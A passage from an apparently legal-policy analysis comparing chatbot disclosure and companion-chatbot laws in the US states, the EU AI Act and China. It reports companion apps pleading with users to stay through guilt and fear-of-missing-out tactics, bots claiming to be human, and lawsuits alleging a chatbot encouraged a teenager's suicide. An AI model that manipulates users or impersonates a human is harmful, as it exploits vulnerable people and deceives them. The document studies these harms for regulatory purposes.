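The FTC wrote such a rule in October 2024. The "click-to-cancel" rule would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. If a customer had signed up online without talking to a representative, whether a live employee or a chatbot, the company could not have required the customer to talk to one to cancel. Dana could still have made her offer to a subscriber who chose to chat, but the company could not have made that subscriber talk to her before cancelling.

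A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. The decision did not affect the federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC had used that law against Amazon. The law is less precise than the rule, so a company can argue that a short conversation with a bot is simple enough.

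California's automatic renewal law more specifically requires businesses to let people who subscribed online cancel online, without extra steps that obstruct or delay them. For a subscriber whose chatbot keeps changing the subject, this requirement is more useful than either of AB 1609's remedies, and it applies whether or not she knows that Dana is a bot.

### Customers who rely on wrong answers

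In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled that Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had told him, as Levi and colleagues report. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

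The customer relied on the answer because it came from Air Canada's own website, so his loss did not depend on thinking he was talking to a person. A bot notice might make some customers want to check an important answer before spending money, but it gives them no way to do so. A customer with no reason to doubt the answer won't ask for a human. The Air Canada customer needed the airline to give correct information or pay for its mistake.

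AB 1609 leaves claims like his intact because its duties add to those under other laws. A company therefore cannot use its bot notice as a general disclaimer, because it chose to have a machine answer on its behalf, even if it clearly told the customer so.

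## Companion and therapy chatbots: duties tied to the type of product

Companies sell companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai as sources of friendship, romance or emotional support. Hundreds of millions of people use them, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp report in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Few conversations with these apps involve a purchase and hardly any concern an election, so SB 1001 rarely applies to them. Since 2025, states have written separate laws for companion chatbots, in which the disclosure duty depends on the type of product.

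### Why SB 1001 misses companionship

In one test conversation, a companion chatbot pleads with its user not to log off. The company behind the bot wants more of her time, which is hard to describe as a sale and does not involve a vote, so a disclosure law limited to commerce and elections may not cover the conversation.

The best counterargument is that many companion apps charge for subscriptions, and someone who spends every evening with her companion is more likely to renew. If talking a customer out of cancelling can count as encouraging a purchase, perhaps a plea to stay online can too. But a subscriber pays the same whether she logs off at nine or at midnight, and a prosecutor would struggle to connect one late night to next month's charge. In apps that carry advertising, extra time brings in money more directly, but the buyer is an advertiser, whom the bot never spoke to. The argument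 is much stronger when the bot asks for money. A companion that says it will be lonely unless the user buys it a virtual gift is plainly encouraging a purchase.

Even that bot might not violate SB 1001, because the law applies only if the operator also intends to mislead the user about the bot's artificial identity. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion knows she is talking to a bot. If it tells her that it missed her all day, SB 1001 doesn't cover that false claim once the company has disclosed that it is a bot.

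People are more likely to mistake a companion bot for a human if they meet it outside a companion app, such as on a dating site. If a dating site uses bots to pose as interested members so that people will pay to reply, SB 1001 fits well, since the site is deceiving people about the bots' identity to make a sale. The law is harder to apply to a romance scammer whose bot asks for a loan, because a loan isn't a purchase of goods or services, but ordinary fraud law covers the scammer.

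### The first companion laws

New York's law, the first to deal expressly with AI companions, took effect on 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalise the conversation;
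- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

The law covers only systems that do all three, so a company could arguably escape it by stopping its bot from asking unprompted questions about feelings. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could cite this exemption for ChatGPT, even though some people use it as a friend.

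New York requires the operator of an AI companion to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law has no reasonable-person test, so the duty applies even if every user already knows the companion is not human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, notes that the law does not explicitly let users sue.

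California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, five months after New York enacted its law. The California law, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition depends on what a bot can do, not how a company markets it, so it could cover a general assistant that people confide in. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter call the definition broad in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*.

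SB 243 treats adults and minors differently. An operator must tell an adult that the bot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. An app advertised as an "AI companion" would mislead few reasonable people, so its adult users may never see a notice. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the bot is AI. It must also, by default, remind the minor every three hours that the bot isn't human and that it is time for a break.

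Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this provision drew attention because the claims could be large. A missing bot notice seems unlikely to lead to many such claims, since a user who knew her companion was a machine would have trouble proving that the missing notice hurt her. The law also requires operators to maintain a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis line, and violating that requirement could support a stronger claim.

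By September 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington had passed companion laws as well. Hawaii's is already in force, and the others take effect in 2027. All twelve states require disclosure and a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, according to Tobey and colleagues. All except New York and Rhode Island impose extra duties for minors. These generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards, such as points, that keep children chatting.

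Washington requires providers to prevent their bots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states prohibit this only when the user is a minor. A notice at the start of a chat doesn't stop a bot from contradicting it later. Meta's chef character, for example, called itself "the real deal" above an AI label. Washington's rule will cover that answer even when the user is an adult. In a state without such a rule, the company could argue that its label was enough.

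### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Some companion chatbots do beg their users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues first checked three sets of real conversations to see whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations, and in more than half of some very long ones. A goodbye clearly signals that the user is about to leave, and the company can design the bot to respond to it.

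The researchers then tested six widely used companion apps, including Character.ai, Replika, Chai and Talkie. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye, and the researchers analysed the reply. Across 1,200 farewells, they reported that the apps used one of six manipulative tactics 37 percent of the time. One tactic is guilt, as in "You're leaving already?" Another plays on the fear of missing out, for example by offering to show the user a new selfie. A third uses language that suggests the bot is physically holding the user back.

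Only the apps were real in these exchanges, although the study calls them "real farewells". The 37 percent figure is good evidence of how the apps behave after a short chat, but it doesn't show how often people encounter the tactics. If companion users say goodbye about as often as people did in the three sets of real conversations, a manipulative reply would appear in roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations. The share would be higher among heavy users, who say goodbye more often.

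In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was low, because most people don't write much more after saying goodbye.

The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. People stayed because they wanted to know what the bot was about to tell them, or because its needy messages provoked them into replying. Neither reaction requires believing that a person is typing, so a bot notice would probably have made little difference.

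The same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would leave the app and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages provoked these reactions most strongly. This gives companies a reason to drop the tactics, but perhaps not a sufficient one. Companion apps lose many of their users anyway, and a company that expects a customer to leave within months may prefer the extra minutes of use now.

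### Loneliness and heavy use

Companions can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion can alleviate loneliness, largely because users feel heard. One dataset from that work covers 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A trial that limited provides little evidence about how companions affect someone who talks to one for hours every night.

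### Whether reminders help

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a companion is AI but start treating it as human anyway. In his view, a reminder "interrupts that process" before an attachment forms. The state's announcement, quoted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, likewise lists the reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

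Their argument is more plausible than the idea that users need the information, but the law's reminders are poorly timed for it. Someone who talks to her companion chatbot for two and a half hours every night will see the opening notice but never a reminder. The law also doesn't define when an interaction is "continuing", so it is unclear whether a break for dinner restarts the three hours. If the goal is to interrupt people, a time limit would do it more reliably than a sentence they have read many times.

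The wording may matter too. New York's notice only has to state that the user isn't communicating with a human, which doesn't correct a user who believes her companion is a machine with feelings. A separate New York State Senate bill would have required a stronger notice, in bold capitals of at least 16 points, stating that the companion is a computer program and "is unable to feel human emotion".

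A stronger notice might also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. A woman who turns to a companion chatbot because she has nobody else already knows that it isn't a person. Telling her again during a bad night could leave her feeling more alone without giving her anyone to call. This and Bores's argument are both predictions about how people will feel, and researchers could test them by randomly assigning users to see reminders or not. Until they do, legislators should be cautious about making reminders more frequent or blunter.

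The farewell study suggests that a law could intervene more usefully when the user says goodbye. It could require the companion to let her leave, much as the click-to-cancel rule would have let subscribers cancel without having to argue first. New York and California have now adopted versions of this idea, but only for minors.

### From reminders to banned behaviour

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second companion law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, describes it as farther-reaching than the state's existing rules. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits twelve "unsafe" features when the user is under 18. These include plainly dangerous output, such as encouragement of suicide, as well as features that concern the chatbot's relationship with the user. A chatbot may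 not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It also may not make emotional appeals, flatter the user, or use personal information shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts to the user, so it includes general assistants as well as companion apps. A company can't rely on a user's word alone that she is an adult. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that every user therefore gets the child's version until the company establishes her age. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

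Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, told lawmakers and the public that the law is deeply flawed and could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The Future of Privacy Forum raised a more specific objection, which Brinsa repeats. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn her. This is a serious flaw that lawmakers could have avoided by instead banning chatbots from using what a child confided earlier to deepen the child's attachment.

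New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its unprompted emotional questions, which the 2026 law prohibits when the user is a minor. A chatbot built only for teenagers that complies with the new law may therefore no longer meet the old definition, in which case its operator has no duty to give the opening notice or the three-hour reminders. The new law partly makes up for this by prohibiting features that deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", but that prohibition does not require the operator to tell them they are talking to a chatbot.

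California's 2026 law, SB 1119, takes a similar approach with more procedure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 July 2027, operators that allow children to use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent it from:

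- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often;
- expressing romantic interest in her;
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

The "reasonable measures" requirement is less strict than New York's law, which could make a company liable for a single bad reply. California adds risk assessments and independent audits, though companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit before 2032.

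SB 1119 also removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Operators must instead give children a notice, in language they can understand, that is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", but the law doesn't specify an interval. By default, it also limits children to one hour per session, which is too short for a three-hour reminder to appear, and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits.

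The dates may leave a gap. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old reminder requirement should end six months before the new notice becomes compulsory. Unless another statute covers that period, operators will have to notify children only under the general rule, which applies when a reasonable person would be misled.

### The companion that pleads

These laws give different answers to the companion test conversation, depending on the user's age and location.

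| User | Does the operator have to disclose the bot? | May the bot plead with her to stay? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult in California | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Yes |
| An adult in New York | Yes, at the start and every three hours | Yes, but from January 2027 the company must first establish that she is an adult |
| An adult in Washington, from 2027 | Yes | Apparently yes, as long as the bot doesn't claim to be human |
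| A 15-year-old in New York, from January 2027 | Yes, if the bot still meets the 2025 definition | No |
| A 15-year-old in California, from July 2027 | Yes, with periodic reminders | No, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

In the test conversation, the bot gives no sign that it is a machine. In New York, the operator would violate the 2025 law if it had not given the required notice. It could fix this by adding one sentence at the start of the chat, and the bot could then make the same plea to an adult. In California, the operator may not have to give an adult this notice at all.

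Treating adults and children differently is defensible, since adults may choose a clingy companion, and some do. But that reasoning doesn't apply to someone who has just said goodbye. That person has told the bot they want to leave, and in the farewell experiments, people who stayed did so more out of curiosity and anger than pleasure.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the death of a 14-year-old boy, ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the company was responsible. Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide. That allegation does not depend on whether Adam mistook ChatGPT for a person. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy reports.

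Both boys died before the first companion laws took effect. From July 2027, a California child, or a parent acting for the child, will be able to sue if the child suffers actual harm because an operator ignored SB 1119's main safeguards. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the other AI and privacy bills of that session leave enforcement to public authorities. SB 1119's main safeguards include the periodic bot notice, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress, which a family could more easily connect to a missing crisis referral than to a missing reminder that the chatbot was a machine.

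Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, without having to prove that a child was harmed. For a company with many young users, these penalties are probably a greater financial threat than individual lawsuits.

### Chatbots that pose as therapists

A bot notice does little about a chatbot that claims to be a therapist, because users need to know whether it is competent to treat them. It can truthfully disclose that it is an AI and still falsely claim to have a licence, which might lead a user to conclude that some authority has approved it to treat patients.

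Several of the twelve companion laws therefore prohibit providers from letting their bots claim to be mental health professionals or to offer licensed care. Colorado extends the ban to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys. At least eight states also have separate laws on mental health chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. With narrow exceptions, Connecticut prohibits a company from offering a companion bot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of offering mental health services, regardless of what the bot claims to be.

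California nearly enacted a broader ban in 2026. SB 903 would have prohibited anyone from offering psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including by claiming that the bot is a therapist (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it but signed AB 1979 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

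AB 1979 stops healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It targets clinics and similar providers, so it probably doesn't affect a companion app unconnected to a clinic. A 2025 law, AB 489, already prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

These rules restrict how a companion may be presented more than what it may do. In California, a companion can still discuss an adult's depression with her every night and suggest what to do about it, as long as the company doesn't present it as a licensed professional. Children will have more protection under SB 1119, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from diagnosing or treating them, unless the companion is designed for that purpose and federal regulators oversee it as a medical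 device.

### Bots between the companion and consumer laws

Every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots that businesses use for ordinary purposes or that have some other narrow function. The exemptions make sense if another law covers those bots, but often no other law does.

Suppose a California gym with $20 million in annual revenue runs a warm, chatty support bot called Sam. SB 243 exempts Sam as long as the gym uses it only for customer service. AB 1609 doesn't apply because it covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 1001 applies only if the gym uses Sam to deceive someone into a purchase. The gym can therefore pass Sam off as a human receptionist when it answers a member's question about opening hours. In Maine, whose consumer law has no revenue threshold, the gym would have to disclose that Sam is a bot if a reasonable person might be misled.

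Other bots fall into the same gap in California:

- A company's internal bot answers employees' questions about sick leave. SB 243 exempts bots used only for a business's operational purposes, and AB 1609 protects customers, not staff.
- The hospital billing bot that AB 1609 exempts is probably exempt from SB 243 too, because it only handles business.
- A character in an online game chats with players about the game and passes for another player. SB 243 exempts it if it can't discuss anything else, and it isn't providing customer service.

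A game character may be harmless, but an employee who confides in a chatbot about her health, thinking it is a colleague, could have good reason to feel deceived.

These exemptions also depend on bots staying within their roles, which is harder for a language model than for a script. If Sam starts discussing a member's divorce with her every evening, the gym may no longer be using it "only" for customer service, and SB 243 could apply. New York's 2026 law exempts a customer service chatbot only if it is unable to respond on other topics. If a shoe shop's bot will also help a New York teenager with her history homework, the shop loses the exemption, and from January 2027 the bot may not suggest to her that it is human or flatter her.

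## The European Union: a duty tied to the interaction itself

In the European Union, a support bot like Sam has to identify itself however small the gym's revenue is. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires suppliers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't depend on a sale, an election or the type of product.

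The article is brief, and most of the detail comes from the guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which appeared on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began to apply. The EU's Official Journal published them on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026). The guidelines do not bind courts, so a company could follow them and still lose a case. National authorities will probably still follow them closely, as the law firm William Fry predicted in its note on the May draft, *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*.

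### Four conditions

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with natural persons (human beings, not companies). The European Commission treats each part of that phrase as a separate condition.

Simple automation does not count as an AI system. The guidelines give as examples an ordinary out-of-office email and a quick reply that follows fixed rules. This exclusion leaves a gap that SB 1001 does not have. If a shop wrote all of Megan's sales talk in advance and used simple rules to choose each line, Article 50(1) would probably not apply, even if customers thought she was a person.

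Interaction means a two-way exchange. One question and one answer are enough, and the system can start the exchange itself. The exchange can happen through text, speech or movement, so robots and robotic pets count. Lawyers at Stibbe add in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that emails count even though replies may not be immediate. Spam filters, translation tools and product recommendations don't count because they don't hold an exchange with anyone.

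The exchange must also be direct. A customer who phones an employee is not interacting with the AI tool that suggests the employee's answers.

The duty applies whether the person is a consumer or someone at work. The receptionist who answered Duplex's call would therefore be entitled to a notice, although AB 1609 would not protect her. The duty does not cover exchanges between machines if no person is meant to receive the output, which becomes important when AI agents bargain with each other.

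None of the four conditions concerns the purpose of the conversation or anyone's intent to deceive. Megan would need a notice even if the shoes really were waterproof, and even if she made her pitch by phone. The provider can be outside the EU as long as people in the EU use the system's output, though incidental or unforeseeable use there is not enough by itself.

### Aims beyond fraud

California's Legislature ended up aiming SB 1001 at fraud, but the EU's aims are wider. The European Commission, drawing on the Act's preamble, says the notice should help people make informed decisions about what a system tells them, avoid relying on it too much and judge how far to trust it. The Commission also lists the risks of impersonation, manipulation at scale, and harm to democracy and to trust in society.

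People can rely too much on a machine without anyone lying to them. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a woman that her chest pain is probably muscular, and she believes it partly because she thinks a nurse is typing. Article 50(1) would cover this conversation in Lyon, but SB 1001 would not cover it in Fresno, because the insurer isn't selling her anything or knowingly deceiving her about her health.

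EFF opposed AB 410, arguing that a duty this broad serves no significant interest. European lawmakers did not face that objection in its American form, because the First Amendment does not apply to them. One consequence is that Article 50(1) has no exception for art or satire, as Lexgo points out. The bot in EFF's example, which mocks people who will argue even with a bot, would have to identify itself, and that would spoil the joke. The Act's exemption for personal, non-professional activity apparently would not help a hobbyist who built such a bot, because it covers only people who use AI systems, not those who develop and release them. The duty probably does not cover @MagicRealismBot, because it posts stories and never answers anyone, so there is no two-way exchange.

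### When a shop hides the notice

The duty falls on the provider, the company or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A business that uses someone else's system is a deployer. A shop that builds its own chatbot and puts it on its website is a provider, but many shops will buy one from a vendor, which makes them deployers.

Suppose the vendor's chatbot opens every conversation with "You are interacting with an AI system", and the shop covers that line with a photograph of Megan. The shop is a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers.

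An authority might pursue the vendor. The European Commission expects providers to keep people effectively informed throughout a system's life, no matter who deploys it. But it limits this expectation to the system "as placed on the market" by that provider, so the vendor could argue that its product displayed a notice until the shop tampered with it. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor had given shops a switch to turn the notice off.

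The shop may also have become a provider. A company becomes one, for example, when it retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name. Covering one line of text is a much smaller change, but the shop has also renamed the bot and presented it as its own. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises businesses to check whether rebranding alone could make them providers, which suggests the question isn't settled.

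Consumer law offers a more direct route. The law firm Reed Smith warns that a missing AI disclosure could count as a misleading omission, which EU law prohibits in dealings with consumers. That would help Megan's customer but not a receptionist who took a bot's call at work. The vendor can protect itself by contract, and William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* recommends terms that restrict the removal of labels. These terms help only if the vendor finds out that the shop has removed a label and is willing to confront a paying customer.

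California avoids this problem by regulating whoever uses the bot. The European approach has a practical advantage, though, because one vendor may supply thousands of shops and can build the notice into all of their chatbots. The vendor is also better placed than a shop to prevent the failure in the Bland AI test, where users easily talked a bot into claiming to be human. EU lawmakers could have had both benefits by adding a short provision barring deployers from removing or hiding the notice.

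### Obviously artificial systems

A provider does not have to give notice if the interaction is obviously artificial to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception resembles the reasonable-person test in California's companion chatbot law, but the European Commission reads it so narrowly that the two laws produce different results.

The provider has to show that the exception applies. It must work out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not design the system for, and then consider how much an average member of that audience would notice. There must be "almost no doubt left" that the system is artificial. It is not enough that people know chatbots exist, because they can still fail to recognise one. If children, elderly people or others who are less likely to recognise AI can use the system, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

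| Usually obvious | Not obvious |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot whose replies could come from a person |
| An office assistant for trained staff who know it is AI | A realistic avatar in virtual reality |
| A diagnostic assistant for trained health professionals | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
| A character in a single-player game that no other person can join | |
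| AI in a home appliance that only helps to operate it | |

The talking cartoon shoe would probably escape SB 1001 but would probably need a notice in Europe, because customers know that shoes can't talk but can't tell whether an employee is typing the lines. The bot that answers employees' questions about sick leave falls into a gap between California's laws, but the European duty applies to it unless the staff have proper training and know that it is AI. A game character that passes for another player gets no exemption, because a person could be controlling a character in a multiplayer game.

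The difference is greatest for companion apps, whose adult users in California may never see a notice. A European provider can't safely rely on having advertised the app as AI, since lonely, elderly or very young people may use it. Reed Smith tells businesses to assume that general-purpose chatbots and helpdesk assistants won't qualify for the exception.

Lawyers writing for Lexgo interpret the exception slightly more broadly and count a clearly labelled chatbot interface as obviously AI. This makes little practical difference, since the label already gives the required notice. Even where the exception applies, consumer law may require a company to tell customers about the AI before they sign up, because it can be an essential characteristic of the service.

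### Replies that an employee sends

An employee can use AI to draft her replies without telling the customer, but only if she properly reviews the drafts and the customer is still mainly dealing with her. A company cannot escape the duty just because an employee could have stepped in. Lexgo explains that copying and pasting the AI's suggestions isn't enough, because the employee must assess them and make her own decisions.

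This will be hard to check from outside. An employee handling six chats at once might look at each draft for two seconds before pressing send, and the customer would see the same text as if the employee had spent five minutes on it. The Commission describes in some detail what a human reviewer must do for AI-written articles, but gives no comparable test for chat replies.

The guidelines are clearer about conversations that a bot begins and an employee finishes, which SB 1001 may not cover. Article 50(1) requires disclosure for the part the AI writes, however much the employee writes afterwards.

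### Police and researchers

Police investigators can use bots that pretend to be people. Article 50(1) exempts from its disclosure duty systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, and the European Commission gives the example of an "AI-undercover agent". The authorising law must specify when and why investigators may use such systems and must protect the rights of others, but it need not name a particular product. Other public authorities with legal power to investigate crimes can also use the exemption.

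The exemption does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. A chatbot that takes burglary reports on a police website must identify itself as AI, and so must a bank's AI fraud hotline or a virtual assistant that collects witness statements. If the police use one system both for undercover work and for answering routine questions, it must identify itself when it answers the questions.

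The AI Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, which is close to the Reddit experiment, researchers testing whether people can tell a talking AI system from a human do not have to reveal which is which. If the Zurich researchers had run their bots on a forum in the EU in late 2026, they could have argued both that this exclusion applied and that they had reviewed every comment. Research ethics and data protection rules would still have applied, and the profiling of users would have been hard to defend under them.

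### One notice or several

The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and each new person who uses the system must receive it. Providers can choose the form as long as it is clear, easy to distinguish from other information and accessible to people with disabilities. The guidelines accept a written greeting or a spoken statement, and recommend combining several methods. They also list notices that are not enough on their own:

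- a sentence in the terms and conditions;
- a hidden watermark or other mark that only software can read;
- a vague reference to an "assistant";
- a general banner such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs".

Google once suggested "I'm the Google assistant" as an opening for Duplex. That would probably not meet the disclosure duty, because the Commission considers the word "assistant" ambiguous. Adding "AI-powered" before "assistant" would fix this.

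In most conversations, one prominent notice at the start is probably enough. The European Commission warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often, but thinks reminders are probably necessary in riskier settings. These include systems that children or other vulnerable people use, AI companions, conversations with people in emotional distress, and advice about money, insurance, law or health.

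Complaints handling is also on the list, so a customer arguing about a refund may need more than the single notice that AB 1609 requires. The law firm CMS advises that an AI phone line should identify itself at the start of a call and again during longer calls.

The guidelines don't specify how often reminders should appear. New York's three-hour rule is easier to follow, but a European provider would have to consider how users interact with the companion, and might conclude that they need a reminder before three hours have passed.

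The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. Utah requires only this of ordinary businesses, whereas Europe requires the opening notice as well. Siri's evasive reply to Walsh would not be acceptable, and neither would the answer Meta's chef character gave, even with an AI label on the screen.

A provider must also address cases where users seem to think a chatbot is human, even if they never ask. If a customer tells a chatbot that it must be exhausted after such a long shift, the chatbot should correct her. No provider can guarantee that a language model will do this every time. Article 50(1) concerns how providers design their systems, so one wrong answer after careful testing might not break the law. However, the guidelines call for disclosure in "all situations" of this kind and do not discuss failures.

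### The test conversations in Europe

The forum bot must disclose that it is AI if it exchanges messages with other users, even though no vote is pending. Dana must do so before trying to talk a subscriber out of cancelling, even if her half-price offer is genuine. The companion must identify itself at the start and probably again later, but Article 50(1) does not stop it from pleading with the user to stay.

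### Content rules

Article 50 also covers content labelling. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add this marking, but chatbots that also generate content got no extra time for the bot notice. Article 50(4) requires professional deployers to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A recorded call in a cloned president's voice, like the one in New Hampshire, would not be an interaction under Article 50(1) because the recording cannot respond, but a professional deployer would have to label it as a deepfake.

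### Fines

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so one with €2 million in turnover would owe at most €60,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. The office also handles AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, even if they were not deceived.

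### Too broad or too weak

Companies' lawyers have mostly criticised the duty for reaching too far. Reed Smith worries that repeated notices will frustrate customers, much as the EU's data protection rules have, and objects that much of the detail appears only in the guidelines. It adds that the guidelines don't fully explain how the rules on interactions and deepfakes fit together, so a talking avatar with a celebrity's face might need one notice or two. The Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, and lawyers writing for Lexgo think the Commission has gone beyond that text by including AI agents that are merely capable of it.

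The complaint about frustration seems overstated, since a one-sentence notice is usually enough and the Commission tells providers to keep notices proportionate. The one about uncertainty is stronger, because companies had only thirteen days to study the final guidelines, even though the Act had been in force for two years. A company can avoid most of the uncertainty by putting a plain notice on every AI conversation. This is easy for a bank or a shop, but it could ruin a game or a work of art that depends on leaving people unsure, and Article 50(1) has no exception for such works.

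Others doubt that a notice achieves enough. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) compares the duty to a multiple-choice exam, in which a correct answer doesn't prove that the student understood the question. A user can likewise see "You are interacting with an AI system" and still trust the system far too much. The Commission's answer is to adapt the wording to the audience and repeat it where the risks are higher. This should help people who missed or forgot the notice more than those who remember it but have become attached to the system anyway.

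The duty also gives people information but no further rights. A European subscriber who learns that Dana is AI gains no right under Article 50 to speak to an employee, a right she would have under AB 1609. The European Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful in other respects, and that consumer and data protection law still apply. The subscriber's remedy therefore has to come from one of those other laws.

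## China: duties tied to synthetic content and human-like services

Since January 2023, China has banned anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal an AI label. In Europe, by contrast, Article 50(1) may not stop a shop from hiding its vendor's bot notice.

Most of China's rules are about labelling content, so they apply whether or not anyone is having a conversation. In July 2026, China added a duty to tell people they are interacting with a machine, but only for services that offer continuing emotional contact. Companion apps have to follow both the new rules and the older ones.

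| Rules | In force since | Trigger | Who must act | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | AI-made content that might mislead the public | Providers of the AI service | Content unlikely to mislead, though providers must still offer a labelling tool |
| Labelling measures and national standard | 1 September 2025 | The same content | Providers, online platforms, app stores and people who post | Visible labels, if a user asks for content without them and accepts responsibility |
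| Human-like interaction measures | 15 July 2026 | Sustained emotional interaction with a system that simulates a person | Providers and app stores | Customer service, work, education and similar tools without such interaction |

### Content that might mislead the public

"Deep synthesis" is Chinese regulators' term for using AI to create or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and two ministries issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions already covered "smart dialogue" that simulates a person, according to the translation in AGORA (2022).

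A provider must conspicuously label such dialogue if it "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The same condition applies to synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. This condition resembles a reasonable-person test, but "might", at least in translation, is easier to meet than "would be misled" in California's companion chatbot law. It applies regardless of the provider's intent or whether the content is true.

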